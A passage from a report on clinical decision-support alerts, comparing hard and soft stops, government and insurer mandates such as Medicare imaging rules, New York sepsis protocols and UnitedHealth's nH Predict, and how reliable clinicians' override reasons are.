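Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. By their count, 79 per cent of the studies that measured health outcomes found an improvement, as did 88 per cent of those that measured process outcomes. TechTarget's article on the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, gives the two percentages the other way round, but both are high either way.

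The same article reports that only half of the studies focusing on patients' health found a benefit, so neither figure can be about patients' health alone. Measures of how hospitals delivered care, including the cost of duplicate tests, improved more often, in 11 of 15 studies. The main argument for hard stops is therefore that they change what clinicians do.

Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons. In the fourth, hard and soft reminders to renew orders for physical restraints worked about equally well. No study compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients, although the Pennsylvania trial suggests that hospitals most need this information before choosing a hard stop.

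The comparisons also provide little evidence about written reasons. Powers and colleagues define a soft stop as an alert that the user can pass by entering a reason, which would include a rule requiring clinicians to justify overrides. But in the comparison that involved duplicate tests, clinicians could pass the softer alert without giving a reason. A hard stop's advantage may be much larger over that kind of alert than over one that requires a reason colleagues will read.

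Eleven of the 32 studies reported unintended effects. These included delays and clinicians avoiding the blocked part of the software. One hospital required clinicians to state the aim of chemotherapy in a note template before they could continue. They recorded the aim no more often than before and said they had stopped using the template. Elsewhere, clinicians seem to have entered false data to get past the block. The remaining 21 studies may have had no such problems, or the researchers may not have looked for them.

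All these percentages are shares of studies, so a small before-and-after comparison counts as much as a large trial. Publication bias probably also makes hard stops look better than they are, because a hospital that installs one, finds that doctors hate it and removes it a month later has little reason to write a paper.

Newer reviews give reason for the same caution. In Bell and colleagues' review, randomised trials of alerts showed a benefit less often than other studies, and only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes, which matter a lot for drugs such as antibiotics. One study recorded a rise in surgical infections, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable. The review groups hard stops with all other alerts that require a response, so its figures cannot show whether blocking an action works better than only requiring a response.

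Hospitals can also change what the ordering screen offers by rearranging order sets and lists of preferred options, so clinicians have nothing to override. Nguyen and colleagues found favourable results in 5 of 13 studies of this approach in primary care, a slightly lower share than the 12 of 28 for alerts.

### Duplicate laboratory tests

The most convincing success for hard stops comes from the Cleveland Clinic, which wanted doctors to stop ordering the same blood test twice in a day. Repeat tests cost money and take blood, and losing that blood can harm some patients. The clinic first tried a pop-up that doctors could dismiss, and they ignored it. According to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (2014), the clinic then blocked the second order and showed the doctor the latest result instead.

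The clinic's medical staff checked the first dozen tests on the list before the block went live, and they insisted that doctors be able to override it by telephoning the laboratory and explaining why they still wanted the test. The list later grew to nearly 1,300 tests, and doctors asked for only a handful to be removed. They phoned the laboratory for 3 per cent of orders.

*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared this block with a softer alert that doctors could override without giving a reason. The block was effective 92.3 per cent of the time and the softer alert 42.6 per cent. The block saved $16.08 per alert, against $3.52 for the softer alert. An earlier report on the block, *Duplicate laboratory test reduction using a clinical decision support tool* (Procop, Yerian and colleagues, 2014), counted 11,790 blocked orders and savings of $183,586 in two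 years. The researchers looked for reports of harm to patients and found none.

Differences between the hospitals, rather than between the alerts, may explain part of the gap between 92 and 43 per cent. Today's Hospitalist reports that the main campus had the block, while the clinic's regional hospitals had only the softer alert. Half the practitioners in those regional hospitals were in private practice, and many might hand a written order to a clerk, who would then have to deal with an alert about the doctor's decision. *Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program* says more generally that an alert is unlikely to change a decision if the only person who sees it is entering the order for somebody else.

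Blocks on repeat tests have also worked outside Cleveland. *Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, often in people already in hospital. ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) describes a study of 15 American hospitals in which testing for the bacterium fell. The hospitals' software used hard or soft stops when a patient had already had the test or had recently taken laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea.

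Fewer tests are weaker evidence of better care here, because hospitals have their own reasons to test less. American hospitals must report each new positive result and face financial penalties if too many come after a patient's third day in the hospital (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026, *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*). A hospital that tests less will report fewer infections even if just as many patients are infected.

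### Clot prevention after serious injury

Injured patients who lie in bed for days can develop blood clots in their legs, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill. Low doses of blood thinners prevent many of these clots but are dangerous for someone who is already bleeding. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, Elliott Haut and colleagues built a checklist into the ordering system for trauma patients. Doctors had to enter each patient's risk factors for clots and any reason to avoid blood thinners. The software then used fixed rules to recommend a treatment.

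Doctors had to complete the checklist, but Medical Xpress' *Preventing deadly blood clots* (2012) notes that they could still override its recommendation. Reviewers count this system among the hard stops, although in practice it only required doctors to consult the recommendation.

Among 1,599 patients treated between 2007 and 2010, the share whose doctors ordered the recommended preventive treatment rose from 66.2 to 84.4 per cent, and the share who had a preventable clot fell from 1.0 to 0.17 per cent. The clot figure measures doctors' ordering as well as patients' outcomes, because the researchers called a clot preventable only if the doctor had not ordered the recommended treatment. Even if the treatments had prevented no clots, the rate would have fallen to about 0.46 per cent because fewer patients were missing the recommended order.

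The share of patients with leg clots, regardless of how doctors had treated them, fell from 2.26 to 0.25 per cent. This is better evidence, though with about 400 patients a year, it means a drop from roughly nine cases a year to one. Clots in the lungs did not become less common. The study had no comparison group, and trauma care may have improved in other ways over the four years. Still, it is plausible that the checklist changed what doctors ordered and that those orders prevented leg clots. Most studies of hard stops lack such a plausible link between the software and patients' health.

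### A compulsory score before a lung scan

A similar requirement failed for scans for clots in the lungs. In *Mandatory assignment of modified wells score before CT angiography for pulmonary embolism* (2016), Geeting and colleagues studied an emergency department whose ordering system required a Wells score before it would accept the order. The system allowed the scan whatever the score, even for low-risk patients. The data covered 96,507 adults who visited over two years.

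The odds that a scan counted as overuse fell by 7 per cent each month after the requirement began, which would compound to a fall of more than half in a year. But doctors ordered about as many scans as before, and the scans found clots about as often. If doctors had been choosing patients at higher risk, more of the scans should have been positive. Geeting and colleagues concluded that doctors had probably inflated the scores gradually, even though no order depended on them.

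The Wells score is easy to inflate because it gives three points if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other explanation, and software can't check what a doctor thinks. The inflation was not necessarily dishonest, since a doctor who has already decided to scan probably believes a clot is likely.

By contrast, Harris, Mehta and colleagues (2017) reported in a small study, *Mandatory Use Of The Wells Score Increases The Positive Yield*, that a higher proportion of scans at one academic medical centre showed clots when the score was compulsory. But that proportion ranged from 12.5 per cent in emergency medicine to 50 per cent in obstetrics and gynaecology, so a change in which departments ordered the scans could have raised the overall figure.

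### When a block is likely to help

| System | How reliable is the rule? | Can the software check the facts? | What does a wrongly stopped patient lose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tests | Right for nearly every test on the list | Yes, from laboratory records | A repeat test, until the doctor telephones or the next day | Far fewer duplicates, no reported harm |
| Clot-prevention checklist | Usually right, with bleeding risks built in | Partly | Very little, because doctors can override | More recommended treatment, fewer leg clots |
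| Warfarin with the antibiotic | Often right, but some patients need both | The drugs, but not the reason for them | Possibly days of urgent treatment | Far fewer orders, four delays |
| Wells score before a scan | Better than doctors on average, with many exceptions | No, part of it is opinion | Nothing, because any score is accepted | Better scores, same scans |

Being certain that a rule is right matters most when the software blocks the action. At Cleveland, the rule was so rarely wrong that the difficulty of getting an exception hardly mattered. The warfarin rule was good by the standards of drug alerts, but it still blocked orders for patients who needed both drugs. With a rule like that, the process for getting an exception matters as much as the rule, and requiring a telephone call is a poor process if a busy doctor can forget to make it.

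The same telephone call did no visible harm in Cleveland because the blocked orders were less urgent and the effects of a delay were easier to reverse. A doctor who gave up on a duplicate test had the last result on the screen and could order another the next day. A patient with a serious infection cannot make up for three days without the right antibiotic. Strom's own example of a good hard stop is one that blocks isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The harm from allowing the order is severe and permanent, and acne treatment is not urgent.

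A hospital can also avoid delaying treatment by stopping clinicians from closing the chart instead of blocking the prescription. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* describes software that did this for patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. This kind of block still takes clinicians' time, even when the alert is mistaken. When the researchers reviewed 284 alerts from the pilot, they judged 107 of them unnecessary or inappropriate.

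If the software cannot check what clinicians enter, they can get past the block without changing their decision. A laboratory's computer can check when a test was last run, but not how worried the doctor is. This cannot fully explain why some blocks work better than others, because the trauma checklist also relied partly on what doctors entered and seems to have worked. Another possible explanation is that doctors who leave out a blood thinner have often forgotten it, so a checklist can remind them, whereas a doctor who orders a lung scan does so deliberately. Four systems are too few to separate these explanations, and only the warfarin block had a randomised trial.

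All four used fixed rules. A predictive model can be nearly as certain as the duplicate-test rule for some patients, as INSPIRE's was for those it classed as low-risk. It also takes much of its data from records that the doctor did not enter specifically for it. But patients with pneumonia can deteriorate within hours, and a block that forced a doctor to find a pharmacist before giving a broad-spectrum antibiotic would risk the same delays as in the warfarin trial.

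Language models are much worse candidates for a full block. A few of AI Consult's red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, and a block would have left Penda's officers no way to refuse that advice. The advice can also change from one run to the next, as it did for some of Kara and colleagues' back-pain patients, so a doctor might get past a block on a scan just by ordering it again.

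## What happened when governments and insurers imposed algorithms?

The Pennsylvania hospitals dropped their warfarin block after it delayed treatment for four patients. Clinicians cannot so easily remove a rule imposed by a government or an insurer, and the people who wrote it may never meet the patients it affects. Congress, state governments and, according to press reports, the largest US health insurer have imposed such rules. Most of the rules relied on fixed criteria or a simple database search. Only the insurer used a predictive model, and none used a language model.

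### Medicare's imaging programme

The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 required doctors to consult software before ordering advanced scans for Medicare patients, but left them free to disagree with the software. The mandate covered CT, MRI, PET and nuclear scans, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* (2023).

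Medicare was to refuse payment for a scan if the claim didn't show that the ordering doctor had consulted the software. The radiologist or scanning facility sends that claim, so radiologists would have lost money because of other doctors' omissions. The law exempted emergencies, hospital inpatients, and doctors with difficulties such as poor internet access.

Congress also planned a tougher second stage. Medicare was to identify the doctors whose orders most often departed from the criteria, up to 5 per cent of those ordering scans, and make them get approval in advance. Doctors would still have been free to disagree about individual patients, but some might have followed advice they doubted to stay out of that 5 per cent.

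Medicare had already tried the idea in a demonstration between 2011 and 2013, and Hussey, Timbie and colleagues reported the results in JAMA in 2015. The software rated doctors' orders for six months without showing them the ratings, then showed them the ratings for the next 18 months. Among orders that the software could rate, the share rated inappropriate fell from 11.1 to 6.4 per cent. But the software found no relevant criteria for about two-thirds of orders in both periods. So of every 100 orders for which doctors had to consult the software, the number rated inappropriate fell from roughly 4 to 2.

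The ratings also depended on what doctors entered, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors learning to describe the same patients differently, as they apparently did with the compulsory Wells score. The ratings are process outcomes and don't show whether patients' health improved.

CMS paused the programme from January 2024 and rescinded its regulations. APS Medical Billing's *2024 Update* (2024), a billing company's notice, attributes the pause to the difficulty of reporting through payment claims. One doctor consulted the software, but a different organisation had to include proof of the consultation on its bill. The Texas Medical Association had long opposed the programme, and its *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* calls the requirements burdensome, costly and duplicative.

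The programme is still suspended in 2026. According to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, CMS no longer approves software for it and has told providers to leave consultation details off their claims. CMS cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so it officially describes the programme as paused for re-evaluation. Because the penalties never began, nobody knows how doctors would have behaved under them, but the demonstration suggests that requiring consultation wastes a lot of effort if the software usually has no advice to give.

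### Compulsory database checks

Most US states keep a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. A doctor who searches it may find that a patient is already getting opioids from four other clinics. Some states let doctors decide whether to search. Others require it, typically with exceptions such as cancer treatment or end-of-life care, and the licensing board may discipline a doctor who doesn't.

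Buchmueller and Carey compared compulsory and optional searches of state prescription databases in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (2018). When states made searches compulsory, the share of people with Medicare drug coverage who obtained opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8 per cent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by over 15 per cent. Databases that doctors were free to ignore had no measurable effect. Broad requirements also worked better than those that applied only when a doctor was suspicious, perhaps because a patient who visits several clinics may not seem suspicious to any of them.

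This is stronger evidence for a consultation mandate than the imaging demonstration. A likely reason is that the database gives doctors information they couldn't get by examining the patient. It also contains facts rather than recommendations, so doctors have nothing to override. The result therefore supports requiring doctors to look at new information, which is different from requiring them to follow advice or explain why they haven't.

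In *Hassle Costs versus Information*, Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024) concluded that opioid prescribing fell under Kentucky's mandate partly because searching the prescription database was a nuisance. That nuisance can deter justified prescriptions as well as unjustified ones. A fall in the number of patients visiting several doctors is a process outcome, which doesn't show whether patients' health improved. The evidence on overdose deaths is mixed, and some people who lose access to prescribed opioids may turn to more dangerous illegal ones.

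### How a law on opioids became an alert

States have also limited how many days of opioids a doctor can prescribe. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports that 31 states passed such laws in five years. From June 2019 to February 2020, researchers interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about how North Carolina's 2017 law worked in practice. The law limits a patient's first opioid prescription to five days' supply for acute pain or seven after surgery.

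The law's limits apply only to patients who have not been taking opioids, and a doctor can write a second prescription of any length. The law doesn't specify how to monitor or enforce the limits, so hospitals had to work that out themselves.

Implementation varied widely. Some systems added links to the text of the law or a warning that a prescription was over the limit. One prescriber had to click yes or no to say whether the order complied. Another described a system in which "you can't order anything that is outside of the law limits". Administrators tended to call all these changes alerts or reminders, even when they seem to have been hard stops.

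At other hospitals, the software filled in a standard number of days for a prescription, which the doctor could sometimes change. One prescriber, whose system filled in three days for acute pain, had long mistaken that default for the legal limit and learned only during the interview that the limit was five. These systems didn't require doctors to record a reason, so a colleague reading the chart couldn't tell whether a three-day prescription reflected the patient's needs or the software's default.

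The penalty was equally unclear. The researchers found little evidence of enforcement, but prescribers still feared losing their licences if their prescriptions seemed inadequate or excessive. One described the required training as all stick and no carrot. An administrator said the hospital could monitor prescribing and give individual feedback to anyone who exceeded the limits. When the threat is this vague, doctors may find it safest to stay well within the limit, even for a patient whom the law would allow more.

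Some prescribers liked the software because it remembered the limits for them. Others had to deal with angry patients and wanted training in explaining the policy. The interviews can't show whether patients had more pain or fewer overdoses, and the researchers noted that it is still disputed whether such laws work. They also cited research suggesting that opioid limits have harmed people with chronic or cancer pain. North Carolina's limits, which apply to first prescriptions for acute and post-surgical pain, were not meant to cover these patients.

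### New York's sepsis protocols

New York's sepsis rules provide the best evidence that an outside mandate can save lives. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients can die within hours. The state introduced the rules after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis in 2012. Doctors had missed it and sent him home.

Since 2013, every hospital in the state has had to adopt a protocol for recognising and treating sepsis. Hospitals could write their own, subject to the state's approval. The usual steps for an adult include blood cultures, a blood test for lactate and antibiotics, all within three hours. Hospitals may build these fixed rules into their software or apply them on paper. Clinicians could leave out a step if they documented the reason, for example that it was unsafe for the patient or the patient had refused it.

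The rules placed the duty on hospitals rather than individual doctors. Hospitals had to send the state data on treatment and patient deaths, and the state published the results. A hospital that ignored the rules risked trouble with its regulator and damage to its reputation, but doctors did not lose money for departing from the protocol.

Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, examined 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals. Staff completed the steps that the protocol required within three hours on time for 82.5 per cent of them. Each hour of delay was associated with 4 per cent higher odds of death. Delays in giving antibiotics were similarly associated with higher odds of death, but delays in finishing the first intravenous fluids were not. So doctors may have had good grounds for exceptions to some parts of the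 protocol but not others.

That study included only patients from New York. *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn et al., 2019) covered about a million hospital stays in New York and four states without such rules.

| | Deaths before the rules | Deaths after the rules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | 4.3 points |
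| Four comparison states | 22.0% | 19.1% | 2.9 points |

Most of the fall in New York's death rate would probably have happened anyway, since deaths fell almost as much elsewhere. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and earlier trends, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the state's death rate was 3.2 points lower than expected two and a half years after the rules began (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). This estimate is larger than the 1.4-point difference in the table because it accounts for those trends and measures the effect at the end of the period rather than the average over it.

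The estimate could still be too high. New York started with a higher death rate, which left more room for improvement. If hospitals also began looking harder for sepsis and found milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment. Still, New York's is the only one of these mandates with a patient outcome measured against a comparison group.

Of these policies, New York's also comes closest to a rule that clinicians must justify overrides, because they had to follow a protocol or document an exception. But the state introduced the protocol, the exceptions, the reporting and the publicity together, so Kahn and colleagues couldn't tell which of them mattered. Publishing death rates might have improved care even if nobody had documented an exception.

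### UnitedHealth's forecasts of nursing home stays

The most disputed case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It uses a model called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will stay, by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients.

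Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT investigated the model in a series of articles, some of which are on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They later reported that naviHealth set its case managers a target based on the forecasts. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, managers had to keep stays within 3 per cent of the forecast in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind with paperwork.

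*STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that the target did not account for differences in patients' health, and that the company's physicians deferred to the algorithm when employees argued for more time.

Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the model's forecasts, which could mean an average across many patients. Nobody could meet that target for every patient, because 1 per cent of 16.6 days, the forecast for one patient, is about four hours. But even an average target gives a case manager a reason to shorten some patients' stays when another patient needs longer. If a manager had 20 patients with that forecast, their stays should total 332 days, give or take about three. If one patient needed ten extra days, the manager would miss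 the target unless the other 19 stays were about seven days shorter in total.

UnitedHealth Group disputes that nH Predict's forecasts decided anyone's coverage. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff arrange home care and safety equipment in time. About 2,000 care coordinators can approve coverage, but only the company's physicians, who number about 122, can refuse it. The company maintains that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast.

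Both accounts could be partly true. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's coverage, although they can choose other dates. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. A coordinator who has to meet a length-of-stay target has a reason to refer more patients around the forecast date. A physician would still make every refusal, but the forecast would have influenced which patients were refused coverage and when.

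### Allegations and findings

Judges have overturned some of the refusals. An algorithm forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. STAT obtained records showing that a naviHealth physician had cited the forecast two days before the refusal. A judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. But this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth.

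Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, had orders to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The model forecast a 15-day stay, and the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after that. She stayed nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000, and a judge later ruled that the insurer should pay in full. These rulings establish that two patients needed more care than their insurers would cover, but not how often the forecasts were wrong.

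*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined refusals more broadly. According to a federal court order that cites it, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital discharge more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Axios (2024) describes the rising denials as refusals of prior authorisation, the process by which the insurer decides in advance whether to cover a stay. The reported targets concerned how long patients stayed once they were there, so the increase is weak evidence about the targets, and it doesn't show that the model caused it.

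The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate is an allegation from a lawsuit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces it to the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to about two appeals, and nearly all the other 998 would go unexamined. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. Potter also gives a reversal rate of more than 80 per cent for appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers generally, so a high reversal rate isn't unique to nH Predict.

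In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana after new reports by the health department's inspector general, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a release from Blumenthal's office. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) acknowledged in its letter to UnitedHealthcare that large insurers claim to be reducing the burden of prior authorisation.

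### Where the lawsuit stands

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, hoping to represent everyone whose care it had refused to cover because of the nH Predict algorithm. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims go ahead. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

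In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over many more documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers records since November 2017 of performance reviews, pay and discipline for the coordinators and physicians who made recommendations about care after hospital stays. If the company punished staff for missing a target, these records should show it. Elkins left the question of whether nH Predict decided coverage for later in the case.

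The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. At the same hearing, Elkins also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had earlier scheduled the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, but that date may slip too.

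As of September 2026, no court had decided whether the model replaced physicians' judgement. Even a verdict may not show whether the model's forecasts were medically sound, because the surviving claims concern what the company promised, and Elkins did not require the company to hand over the model's data, rules or source code.

### Consulting, complying and hitting a target

| Mandate | What was compulsory | Exceptions | Penalty | What was measured |
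|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare imaging | Consulting the software | Emergencies, inpatients, hardship | Planned refusal of payment, never applied | Whether orders met the criteria |
| Prescription databases | Searching the patient's record | Vary by state, often cancer or end-of-life care | Usually possible discipline by a licensing board | Patients using many doctors or pharmacies |
| North Carolina opioid limits | Keeping first prescriptions to five or seven days | Later prescriptions, patients already taking opioids | Unclear, but doctors feared for their licences | Left to each hospital |
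| New York sepsis rules | Having and following a protocol | Documented medical reasons or patient refusal | Action by the regulator, published results | Treatment times and deaths |
| nH Predict, as reported | Keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast | None for differences in patients' health | Discipline or dismissal | Days in the nursing home |

If a rule only requires doctors to consult an algorithm, they can comply without changing any decision, so the benefit depends on whether the algorithm provides useful information. If doctors must follow the algorithm unless an exception applies, they have a reason to consider whether the patient is an exception. This works only if they know that exceptions exist, which North Carolina's software did not always make clear. A numerical target is worse at encouraging this judgment because even an exception with a good written reason counts against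 the person who allows it.

The target also came from a company that pays for every extra day. New York had no such stake in whether patients got antibiotics, and it measured deaths, so it could have noticed if its protocol was increasing them. An insurer that checks only whether stays match a forecast will not learn that a patient went home too soon. It would also have to track outcomes such as falls at home or returns to hospital.

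Nursing homes, like insurers, have money at stake. STAT reported that they had for decades profited by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for unnecessary care. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control such costs. A nursing home's request for another week may not be what the patient needs, and somebody has to be able to question it.

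But a forecast of how long similar patients stayed is a poor way to question it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of the average stay will be too short for many patients, and a case manager needs to know which ones. Enforcing the forecast could also make it look more accurate than it is. If insurers end stays on the predicted day, the records will show patients leaving that day, and a model retrained on those records would learn that such patients need no more time.

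## Are the recorded reasons true and useful?

The reasons clinicians record for overrides can be misleading, because clinicians also want their orders to go through.

The doctor treating the man with three weeks of back pain might leave the reason box empty, or write "back pain", which is true but doesn't explain why this man needs a scan when most people with back pain don't. The doctor might also write that six weeks of physiotherapy had failed when the man has had none, or tick "leg weakness" on the order form when he has none, so that the alert never appears. The invented physiotherapy and the false tick are gaming if the doctor knows they are untrue. An empty box or a vague phrase is poor record-keeping but not deception. A hospital that reads only the override reasons will miss the false tick, because the doctor doesn't have to give a reason when no alert appears.

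### What clinicians write

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) covers 560 reasons that 50 primary care clinicians typed during three pilot projects in Chicago in 2019. All three used fixed rules and an accountable justification prompt. One discouraged opioids, another discouraged risky drugs for older people, and the third, a pilot for BEAGLE, discouraged PSA and urine tests.

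Clinicians typed a reason about 64 per cent of the time; otherwise, the software recorded that they had given none. They gave reasons for 76 per cent of the opioid alerts but only 21 per cent of the alerts about tests. The average reason was 29 characters long, slightly longer than "acute pain, short course".

Many clinicians just named a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety" or "kidney stone". Others gave some context, such as "has tried 4 other therapies" or "has been on for years and stable". Others noted a conversation with the patient, sometimes with just the word "discussed". Three physicians rated how well each reason justified the decision.

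| Subject of the alert | Reasons rated | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 331 | 21% | 2% | 76% |
| Risky drugs for older people | 191 | 35% | 6% | 60% |
| PSA and urine tests | 38 | 61% | 34% | 5% |

For about two-thirds of the reasons overall, the physicians couldn't tell whether the reason was appropriate. Reasons for tests were the easiest to judge, probably because one symptom can show whether a test is worthwhile. The physicians accepted "suprapubic tenderness and urgency", which suggests a bladder infection, and rejected "cloudy urine with odor". Whether a patient needs an opioid depends on how bad the pain is and what else the patient has tried, which is hard to convey in 29 characters.

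These ratings measure how convincing a reason sounds, not whether it is true. The physicians rated "have exhausted alternatives" as appropriate, although they could not check whether the patient had tried any. They rated "kidney stone" as uncertain, although it is a specific diagnosis that a scan can confirm. Brown and colleagues suggest that such reasons could be the basis for measuring individual clinicians' performance. If a hospital did that without checking charts, clinicians would soon learn which phrases score well.

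### Poor notes and sound decisions

A doctor can make a good decision and still write a poor entry, because the box is rarely the only place where the doctor explains the decision. Brown and colleagues' raters saw only the box, although one of the longer entries began by referring readers to the visit notes. Doctors who have just written up a visit have little reason to repeat themselves. Radiology Business' *Compared with clinician notes, EHR-based imaging orders are incomplete* reports that scan orders were less complete and less reliable than the notes on the same patients.

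Clinicians who don't record a reason may still have a good one. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study of overridden warnings about drug combinations, prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing in 80 cases. A reviewer found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. Similarly, HealthExec's *AIM* reports that Karen Kmetik and colleagues checked 592 records in which software had found that a patient with coronary heart disease wasn't getting a recommended drug. In 74.6 per cent, the chart showed either a prescription or a valid exception that the software had missed. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a reviewer who looks for a reason may find one that the doctor never considered.

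Clinicians' reasons can also prove sound when reviewed. In a study by Stephen Persell and colleagues, doctors recorded 650 exceptions to fixed-rule advice on chronic disease and prevention over seven months. They gave no medical reason for 36. Colleagues reviewed the other 614 and judged 93.6 per cent of them appropriate, according to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010). These doctors recorded standardised exceptions to specific quality measures, whereas most of the reasons in Brown and colleagues' study were too vague to judge.

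Payment did not depend on these exceptions, and the researchers warned that the results might differ if it did. Finding the few bad exceptions also took a lot of work. Each review took less than five minutes, but it took 65 reviews, or up to about five and a half hours, to produce one change in a patient's care.

### Checking entries against the facts

A few researchers have compared what clinicians entered with the hospital's other records. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, emergency doctors who ordered a scan for lung clots had to enter the result of the patient's D-dimer blood test. The software used a fixed rule and advised against scanning low-risk patients whose result was normal. Gupta, Raja and Khorasani (2014), in *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, checked every entry against the laboratory's own record. Of 1,296 orders in 2011, the entry was accurate in 1,175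 (90.7 per cent). In 55 of the other 121 orders, the error kept an alert from appearing.

Ridley reports in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* that in 15 of those 55 orders, the doctor entered a raised result although the laboratory had already reported a normal one. In the other 40, the doctor recorded that nobody had ordered the test, although the laboratory had a normal result. Doctors later cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, and the other 34 found no clot.

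Every error that affected the alerts favoured the scan, and the other 66 errors made no difference. Honest mistakes could produce this suspicious-looking pattern, because a doctor who typed "normal" by mistake would have seen an alert and could have corrected the entry, whereas no alert would have followed a mistake that let the order through. Some doctors may also not have known that a colleague had ordered the test. The 15 results wrongly entered as raised, about 1 per cent of all orders, are the hardest to explain as honest mistakes. The researchers didn't study doctors' motives, despite the headline of Ridley's article.

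The 4.2 per cent figure also includes many doctors who had no reason to enter false data, because their patients were at high risk or had a genuinely raised result, so the rate must be higher among doctors whose scans the software would have advised against. False test results can be detected by checking laboratory records, but there is no such check for false opinions of the kind that probably inflated the compulsory Wells scores.

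Researchers can also check whether prescribers do what they promised. "Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason for overrides in both *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (218 of 496 overrides) and *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (33 per cent). For overrides that had passed the initial screening as appropriate, the reviewer in the first study looked in the charts for the promised tests and dose changes. The reviewer also checked claims that patients had already tolerated both drugs, and counted a claim as confirmed if the patient had taken the newer drug long enough for it to reach a steady level in the body.

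| Reason given | Overrides checked | Confirmed by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

Claims about the past were much more reliable than promises. A doctor may have meant to keep a promise and forgotten, or another clinic may have done the test, so a broken promise isn't necessarily gaming. But a colleague who reads "will monitor" and assumes somebody is checking the patient's blood will usually be wrong. Experience didn't improve follow-through. The figures imply that staff physicians followed through on 47 per cent of their overrides, compared with 75 per cent for other prescribers.

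Reviewers judged 68 per cent of all the overrides in that study appropriate. The share falls to 43 per cent if the chart must also support the reason or show the promised action. The study covered the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so others may more often do what they said they would.

### An outbreak that existed only on paper

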